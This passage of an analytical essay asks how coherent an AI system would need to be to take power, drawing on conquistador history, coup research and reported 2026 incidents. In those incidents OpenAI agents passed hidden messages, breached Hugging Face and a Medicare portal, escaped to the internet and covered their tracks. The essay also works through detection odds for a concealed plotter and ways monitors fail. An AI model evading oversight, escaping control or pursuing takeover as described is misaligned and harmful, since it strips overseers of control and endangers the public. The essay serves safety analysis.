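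The model can fit both cases. Nazi ideology lowered *q*, because each officer knew what the others' soldiers believed. In Japan, the emperor's order probably changed *c* as well. If an officer values loyalty at 100 or more, he won't join the coup however likely he thinks it is to succeed.

### A title, a constituency and a face

Kokotajlo's picture of conquest as diplomacy resembles Singh's account of coups. Kokotajlo writes that a conqueror succeeds partly by "offering a better Schelling point than rival claimants to the throne". A Schelling point is the option people choose when they cannot confer, because each expects the others to choose it. For example, two strangers who had to meet in New York without naming a place might both try Grand Central station.

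An AI system would be a poor Schelling point at present. It has no title, and no regiment, party or region regards it as its own. Its lack of a face also matters. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh says people believe a general who appears on television and announces that he has taken charge, because he would be unlikely to do so unless he expected to succeed. The general will probably die if he is wrong. An AI system with copies elsewhere risks much less by making the same announcement, so the announcement is weaker evidence that it will win.

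The Turkish plotters of 2016 had a similar problem. They made a newsreader read an unsigned statement, which Singh thinks lacked credibility, and President Erdoğan soon answered them on another channel through an aide's phone. Orbach concludes instead that no one can now silence every channel for long enough. On either account, an AI system that forged a video of a general taking power would have difficulty, since the real general could appear and deny it.

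Officers might also refuse to join an AI system they expected to win. Capozza argues that a reputation for savagery helps plotters only up to a point, because a junta can become too frightening to be worth joining. An officer would have little to gain from helping an AI system if he thought it would replace him with a machine as soon as it could.

### Ruling through someone in office

An AI system could avoid most of these difficulties by acting through a person who already holds office, such as a president or a general. That person would hold the title and appear in public, and might not know that they were serving the system's purpose. If they relied on the system for briefings, drafts and forecasts, it could influence their decisions by choosing what to tell them.

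This would require the system to be quite consistent in what it said, though only to a few people. The official would remember last month's advice, or his staff would have it on file. If one instance recommended a treaty on Monday and another dismissed it on Thursday, he might start asking for a second opinion. A system that ruled by blackmail would have to be even more consistent, because an official who found that it had forgotten its threats would stop obeying.

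The official would make up for some of the system's other weaknesses by carrying a policy forward from day to day, explaining it to his colleagues and repairing small blunders. But a front man can lose his authority, as Moctezuma did, or turn on his masters, as Manco did. Elected officials also leave office, so a system that needed ten years in power might have to win over two or three presidents in turn, each bringing advisers who had reasons to distrust their predecessors.

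Singh's findings suggest that a front man would be most useful while a coup is being carried out. Officers would only need to believe that this general was going to win, which they could do without knowing who had written his speech.

### Having no subjects

An AI system that did not need human labour would not need human obedience either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises three ways the philosopher Adam Bales thinks AI systems could disempower people. They could dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them so that they could not get what they wanted, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. Of these, only domination requires people to obey.

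Chin describes a scenario of sudden loss of control in which a superintelligent system creates biological weapons and builds drones, and humanity dies out. He says that arguments for this kind of takeover usually do not spell out the physical steps. Such a system would not have to keep its word to anyone afterwards, and it could ignore the problem of legitimacy.

The system would still have to behave very consistently beforehand, because until it struck, every instance would have to seem harmless to the people who could switch it off. It would therefore need more agreement between instances than a system that ruled through an official, as well as the persistence that any system working without people needs.

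### Decisions handed over one at a time

People might also give AI systems power openly because the systems are useful. A bank might let a model approve small loans, then large ones. A ministry might let a model draft rules, and later stop reading the drafts closely. This is the largest difference from the conquistadors, because nobody has to plan a seizure of power and there is no moment when defenders could resist it.

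Humans have also gained power by being handed it rather than by conquest. The Frankish kings of the seventh and eighth centuries left more and more of their government to officials called mayors of the palace. By 751 the mayor, Pippin, was already running the kingdom. He needed legitimacy only at the end, to take the crown, and he deposed the last king of the old dynasty after the pope had agreed that whoever held the power should have the title.

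The Japanese emperor had also left daily government to others, but in 1936 he could still take a decision back. His generals accepted his right to give orders and had soldiers who would carry them out. Delegation becomes dangerous when people can no longer take decisions back. They may keep the legal right to overrule an AI system after they have lost the staff and knowledge to manage without it.

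*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains how this could happen without any single AI system aiming at it. The economy, culture and the state serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to take part in them. If AI systems can fill these roles more cheaply, competition pushes institutions to use them, which leaves those institutions with less reason to do what people want. The changes reinforce each other, since companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them. As Chin and colleagues summarise the argument, people could end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

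Small transfers of power can add up quickly. If institutions hand AI systems a fifth of the remaining human decisions each year, people will make about half of the decisions they make today after three years, and about a tenth after ten. Chin compares gradual loss of control to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to wipe almost $1 trillion off American shares within half an hour. Prices soon recovered, so the crash was hardly a loss of control over the economy, but traders had spent years handing decisions to the programs that made it possible.

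Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two related dangers. In the first, people train AI systems on goals that are easy to measure, and the systems pursue the measure at the expense of what people care about. For example, a police force might reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing any. As more of society runs this way, people find it harder to notice or correct the problem. In the second, systems learn to seek influence and behave well as long as that keeps them in favour. A war or disaster might then cause many of them to fail or turn on people at once, when society depends on them too much to recover.

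Only the second danger involves hidden aims. The systems would not need a common plan, because the same shock could give all of them a reason to stop cooperating. In that respect they would resemble officers who change sides when they see others doing it.

One objection is that people cannot lose control they never had. Chin and colleagues attribute to Lee (2021) the view that humanity never controlled its technology. This is a fair warning against idealising the past, since no voter has ever controlled the world economy. But Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and by that definition people have a good deal of it and could lose some. A stronger objection may be that people who still owned the machines and could vote would notice their decline and ask loyal AI systems to help reverse it. They might well succeed if they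 acted together, but a company or country that held back alone would fall behind its competitors.

### The steadiness that delegated power requires

To receive authority, an AI system has to be reliable enough for an institution to prefer it to a person. It has to do ordinary work consistently from one run to the next, but only about as consistently as its employer demands. It does not need to remember a plan or keep a secret. Its successor can take over its authority without sharing its aims, because the authority belongs to the position.

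A weak tendency shared by all instances of a model could still move power in one direction. Suppose the instances make independent recommendations, each of which moves one decision from people to machines or back again, and 50.5 per cent favour the machines. After 10,000 recommendations, the expected gain for the machines is 100 decisions, which is no larger than the typical random variation. After a million, the expected gain is 10,000 and the typical variation only 1,000, because the slight bias accumulates while random errors largely cancel out. No instance would have to remember what the others had done, and someone reading any single recommendation would find nothing wrong with it.

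This would work only if institutions followed the advice, and someone who tracked the totals could detect the bias long before the end. But it shows that AI systems don't need the kind of coherence Cortés relied on, a single purpose held for years, when the same small preference turns up in every run.

### Whether this counts as seeking power

Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* counts an AI system as trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help it take over. By that test, a loan model that receives more authority because it works well is not seeking power, but a model that recommends its own promotion because it expects to use the authority later is, even if it acts slowly and legally. A model with the slight bias described above might or might not be seeking power, depending on what caused the bias.

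AI systems could therefore take over without trying to, if they ended up with control and people could not take it back. Chin and colleagues argue that people can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, because disruption alone might be enough. In that case there is no new ruler, and the comparison with conquest no longer applies.

If people hand power to an AI system that makes no attempt to take it, the system doesn't need most of the coherence that Carlsmith requires for an attempt. This supports the view that an AI takeover does not require a coherent planner, but the support comes from an argument about institutions, not from the example of the conquistadors. It also depends on people continuing to hand over decisions. A system that wanted to speed up the process, or to stop people from reversing it, would have to plan.

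### Trade as an alternative to conquest

An AI system with aims of its own might also prefer to pay for what it wants. Matthew Barnett, formerly of Epoch AI, has argued that lawful trade would serve most AI systems' aims better than war. War is risky and destroys wealth, while a system that could earn money could buy computing power, hire people and hold property protected by law. People with very different values already mostly buy from their neighbours instead of robbing them.

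Carlsmith's framework gives the argument some support, because an AI system weighs its best alternative only against takeovers that are actually available. Someone might like to rule a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but not want one he first had to destroy with nuclear weapons. A system that needed other AI systems' help would also have to share what it won. People could make trade more attractive by giving AI systems more of what they want without a fight.

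Suppose the world is worth 100 units, a war would destroy 30 of them, and the AI system has a 60 per cent chance of winning the rest. It can expect 42 units from fighting, and people can expect 28. Any peaceful division that gives the system between 42 and 72 units leaves both sides better off than a war.

Barnett's critics can accept this and still worry about the terms. If the system had a 99 per cent chance of winning a war that destroyed only one unit, a peaceful bargain would still be possible, but it would leave people with between one and two units out of 100. Trade offers little protection to people whose work is no longer worth much. They might still have something to sell to AI systems that did everything better, but the price might not be enough to live on.

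Bargains also have to last. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1995 that two sides may fight even when a deal would benefit both, if one of them is growing stronger and cannot commit to not demanding more later. An AI system that expected to become much more powerful would face this problem. To make its promises credible, it would have to keep them for years, across thousands of instances and several generations of models. Courts could help by enforcing its promises, but an AI system generally cannot own property or enforce a contract in its own name, and a court can bind only a party that is weaker than the state.

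The peaceful route may therefore require more consistent words and actions than conquest does. If an AI system were erratic, nobody might trade with it, and it would then have less to lose by trying force. Even a reliable partner may keep only some of its promises once it no longer needs the other side. Tlaxcala kept a favoured status under Spanish rule, as one commenter on Kokotajlo's talk noted, but the Spaniards broke their treaties with their native allies and took control of the whole region.

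## Defenders who know the danger

When Tlaxcala's leaders allied with Cortés, they knew little about what Spaniards had done to the peoples of the Caribbean. People who might face an AI takeover have had more warning. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and writers and researchers have discussed the danger ever since. Informed defenders ought to be harder to surprise if they act on what they know, so an attacker might need to be more coherent than Cortés was.

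### What Moctezuma and Atahualpa knew

Moctezuma heard about the Spaniards before Cortés landed. Grijalva's ships traded on the Gulf coast in 1518, and according to the Florentine Codex, Moctezuma then posted lookouts along the shore. Soon after Cortés landed the next year, an Aztec governor came to meet him. Díaz writes that the governor brought painters, who drew the ships, horses, cannon and men for Moctezuma to see. Kokotajlo had predicted that Aztec leaders would know much less than Cortés did. He still thought so after reading a long nineteenth-century history, but the quality of their intelligence gathering surprised him.

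The paintings showed what the Spaniards looked like but not how they fought. The Aztecs learned only in battle what cannon and ships could do and that the Spaniards would attack at night, and they never quite mastered using pikes against cavalry. Moctezuma did have one clear warning when the Spaniards and their allies massacred thousands of people at Cholula in October 1519. Historians still argue about why he let them into his capital about three weeks later.

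Atahualpa also knew that the Spaniards were coming. His envoy spent two days among them and reported that they were no fighters and 200 men could tie them all up. Atahualpa had tens of thousands of soldiers near Cajamarca, but he let Pizarro climb through mountain passes that a small guard could have held. He then went to meet Pizarro with a mostly unarmed retinue.

### Practice in first contact

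Jared Diamond, who retells the envoy's story in *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, thinks nothing in Atahualpa's experience had prepared him for invaders from overseas. But the Spaniards had writing, which gave them some knowledge of thousands of years of other people's wars.

One objection is that Pizarro could not read. Diamond answers that he still belonged to a literate culture. But Pizarro could learn what he most needed to know about Mexico by talking to people who had been there, and he met Cortés in Spain before his last voyage. Atahualpa could also imagine treachery. Spanish accounts say he admitted in captivity that he had planned to seize the Spaniards, sacrifice some of them and castrate others. If that is true, he erred more by underestimating the danger than by trusting the Spaniards.

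Kokotajlo gives more weight to experience. Cortés had spent fifteen years in the Caribbean and had taken part in the conquest of Cuba, and Pizarro had been in the Americas for thirty years. They had seen several first meetings between Europeans and local peoples, while each of those peoples had seen only its own. Kokotajlo thinks that if the Aztecs had been sent to Spain and Hispaniola as invisible observers twenty years before Cortés landed, they would probably have crushed him and many much larger invasions after him.

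No AI system has practice in taking over a country, so AI systems lack one of the conquistadors' main advantages, if Kokotajlo is right about how much practice mattered. But people have no practice in resisting an AI takeover either, and decades of discussion may help them no more than Moctezuma's paintings helped him. AI models also learn from a huge written record that includes histories of coups and published research on how to catch a rogue AI system.

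Training can give a model practice in some of the early steps. In its technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI says the model behind most of the activity had trained during the weeks when agents were already using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. Such a model has some experience of evading restrictions, but none of fighting an army or governing a state.

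### Ten thousand actions

Pizarro hid his men in the buildings around the square at Cajamarca for less than a day. An AI system preparing to seize power might have to stay hidden for months, through everything that each of its instances did. Suppose that a share *a* of its actions would give it away to anyone who looked closely, and that defenders notice a share *b* of those. If the actions are independent, the chance that *n* of them all pass unnoticed is

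(1 − *ab*)ⁿ.

If one action in 1,000 is revealing and defenders notice 10 per cent of those, the system has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 actions unnoticed. The table keeps the rate of revealing actions at one in 1,000 and varies the share that defenders notice and the number of actions.

| Revealing actions that defenders notice | 1,000 actions | 10,000 actions | 100,000 actions |
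|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 10% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% | practically nil |

If defenders notice 10 per cent of revealing actions, the system could reveal itself in no more than about one action in 9,500 to have a 90 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 actions unnoticed. This requires unusual consistency from run to run, as does keeping a secret among copies. The system could retry after a harmless mistake, but not after being noticed, because the defenders would remember what they had seen.

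To stop a plot, defenders must not only notice something odd but also understand it and be able to act on it. If they understood one in five of the revealing actions they noticed, and acted on half of those, only 1 per cent of revealing actions would lead to a response. The system's chance of getting through 10,000 actions without a response would then be 90 per cent instead of 37.

Atahualpa's generals knew where he was and had the armies to attack, but they failed to do so because he had ordered them to hold back.

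The formula also treats every action alike, although one discovery usually makes people look harder for the next. But people may start to ignore alarms if they are frequent and nearly always have harmless causes.

### Ten weeks at OpenAI

The events of 2026 allow a rough test, because OpenAI has published dates for what its agents did and what its staff noticed. In *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026), two OpenAI employees trace the trouble to 7 May. OpenAI's report begins with 8 May, when an agent accidentally left a file in a shared software store, and dates the first deliberate message to 12 May.

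By about 26 May, a team inside the company had seen an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff who investigated traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, they found that agents had taken control of the store. They shut it down and repaired it. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board working the next day.

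The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. In Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI security engineer Michael Dalton said they spread through several parts of those systems in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, and announced it on 16 July. It did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

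OpenAI got in touch the following day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It connected the attack with its agents on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. The discovery came 69 days after the first message, 55 days after a team had seen the board in use, and 23 days after the June alert.

OpenAI's staff had noticed the activity several times, so the delay came mostly from failing to understand it. In early July, the people in charge of responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. The activity was also harder to understand because an alarm about hacking means little in a test where agents are supposed to hack. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), California later alleged that OpenAI had mistaken the June activity for part of the test.

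OpenAI could have monitored these tests better. It had not used the automatic review system that it has for its public products. When it later ran that system on some of the agents' records, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company could also have guessed where to look. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the hardest 22 per cent of the test.

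METR and Redwood Research found that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, yet the agents still went unnoticed for a long time. This suggests that AI systems plotting against an inattentive company might not need to hide their plans very consistently. But these agents were not preparing to seize power, and staff might have taken messages about doing so more seriously.

### Eighty-four days

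While those agents were trading messages, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website and nobody noticed. OpenAI had asked it to research spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events using emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. On 19 June, after failing to get private data from one public body, the agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

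OpenAI's security team had recorded its agent's breach of Australia's Medicare portal by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. It waited four more weeks before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tips from the public. Staff found the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* puts the gap between the agent's first access and the email at 84 days. The public learned of the breach about two weeks after the email, as Coker (2026) reported on 24 September in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

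The portal's defences blocked the agent repeatedly before it found a way round them, but nobody at the agency realised that anyone had got through. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the attack was not very sophisticated. He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered it without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

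OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had read patients' records. The incident may have done little harm, but it shows that some defenders know much less about the danger than others. A researcher at an AI company may have thought about takeover for years, while the person who checks a government inbox once a day may never have considered it. An AI system could choose to work where the defenders know least, much as Cortés benefited from facing peoples who had never met a Spaniard.

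The Medicare breach was one of many. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Infobae, the state also says that only 27 of those cases were public. In May, before the Hugging Face attack, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from several large companies acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* adds that some of those agents tried to cover their tracks.

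### Warnings and responses

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it did act. By 23 July it had shut down all work with the family of research models behind most of the attack. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August it paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. It also delayed the release of its next model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In mid-September it disclosed six more incidents under a new policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

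The next escape came days later, on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models until 1 October. In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI calls this an 11-day pause, which means it counted from the escape. California counts five days, apparently starting from the announcement on 25 September.

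OpenAI used the short pause to look for weaknesses. It set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments, and they found several ways to reach the internet, which it then closed. It said it had found no easy route that agents could also have hidden from its monitors. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found flaws, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the repairs.

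That flaw matters more than an ordinary way out of a test. In the earlier calculation, it would reduce the share of revealing actions that defenders notice, perhaps to almost nothing while it lasted. Agents who used it would then need much less discipline.

Governments responded more slowly. In November, California sued OpenAI, seeking damages and a court order to stop the alleged conduct. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company had found. Australia began considering mandatory reporting of such incidents and planned AI safety legislation for 2027. The large AI companies signed a nonbinding agreement with the White House to develop AI responsibly.

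Governments also have reasons not to slow AI down. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI-related investment in California reached $366 billion in 2026 and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. A government in that position can understand the danger well and still find a long halt too expensive. A company may reach the same conclusion if it expects its rivals to continue.

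People might respond much more strongly to a real attempt at seizing power than to a possible danger. Pausing as a precaution costs a company money for an uncertain benefit, whereas people who knew that an AI system was taking control of a country would have little reason to worry about revenue. But by then they might be unable to stop it.

### When defenders cannot tell

A plotter needs careful concealment only if defenders can recognise a plot when they see enough of it. Some researchers expect people to lose that ability as AI systems become more capable. If millions of systems are doing work that no person can follow, a plotter's actions may look no stranger than the other systems' actions. People could train a model to report that a conspiracy exists or that none does, and have no evidence to settle which report was true.

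Using other AI systems as monitors does not necessarily help, because people have to train the monitors too. Suppose a monitor gains a point when human reviewers confirm its warning and loses a point when they reject it. If reviewers recognise 90 per cent of simple attacks, the monitor gains an average of 0.8 points for each simple attack it reports. If they recognise only 1 per cent of subtle attacks, it loses an average of 0.98 points for each one it reports. It will learn not to report the subtle attacks, which people most need to hear about, even if it is not disposed to help the attacker.

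In these conditions, an AI system could seize power without hiding very consistently. Its instances might contradict one another or leave traces everywhere, and people would still not know what the traces meant. Defenders would know about the danger in general, as they do now, but not whether it was present. This is the strongest reason to doubt that an AI system needs to be more coherent when defenders are informed.

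Defenders can still act on a suspicion. OpenAI shut down its research models within days of connecting them with the attack, long before anyone had worked out what the agents were trying to do. A plotter would have to avoid looking suspicious enough to be worth switching off, which is easier if people depend on it. It would also have to get through the earlier period when people could still follow much of what it did. With AI help, the investigators of the July attack could still work out the agents' main projects and many of their motives.

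### Striking too early

A plotter who waits for defenders to lose track also risks another plotter acting first. On one reading, Cortés moved early against Mexico for this reason. Spanish power in the Americas was growing, so a later, larger expedition would have had better odds, but another captain might have led it. Several AI systems with different aims could face the same choice. Each might want to seize valuable, poorly guarded resources, such as data centres, before a rival did, even though this would start a war with humans, which it might lose.

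Suppose an AI system would have a 30 per cent chance of success if it acted now and an 80 per cent chance in a year. With no rivals, it should wait. But if there is a 70 per cent chance that a rival will move first and leave it nothing, waiting gives it only a 24 per cent chance. A perfectly rational system would then act now, even though the attempt would fail seven times in ten. Help from people could also bring the attempt forward if it raised the chance of immediate success.

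A system that acts early doesn't have to maintain its aim and keep it secret for as long. But it also has to fight defenders before it has a large advantage, which leaves less room for mistakes during the attempt. Disagreement among AI systems would thus make takeover attempts more frequent but, on average, less dangerous, and a failed attempt would give defenders their first real case to study.

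The Aztecs had such an opportunity after they drove Cortés out in June 1520. By the time of the siege, they had learned to fix captured swords to long poles for use against horses, and they drove stakes into the lake bed to trap his ships. Cortés had those ships because he had also learned from his defeat.

An AI system may also learn from another system's failed attempt. On 19 July, six days after the breach of Hugging Face ended, agents running on a different OpenAI model found credentials and code that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI reports that the agents used these to regain administrator access to the software store. Defenders who want to benefit from a failure therefore have to find everything the attackers left and keep records of the attempt out of later models' training data.

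The early failed attempts that defenders learn from will come mostly from systems that were hurried, careless or badly coordinated. A more patient system may leave nothing to study until it acts, and defences based on those failures may not stop it.
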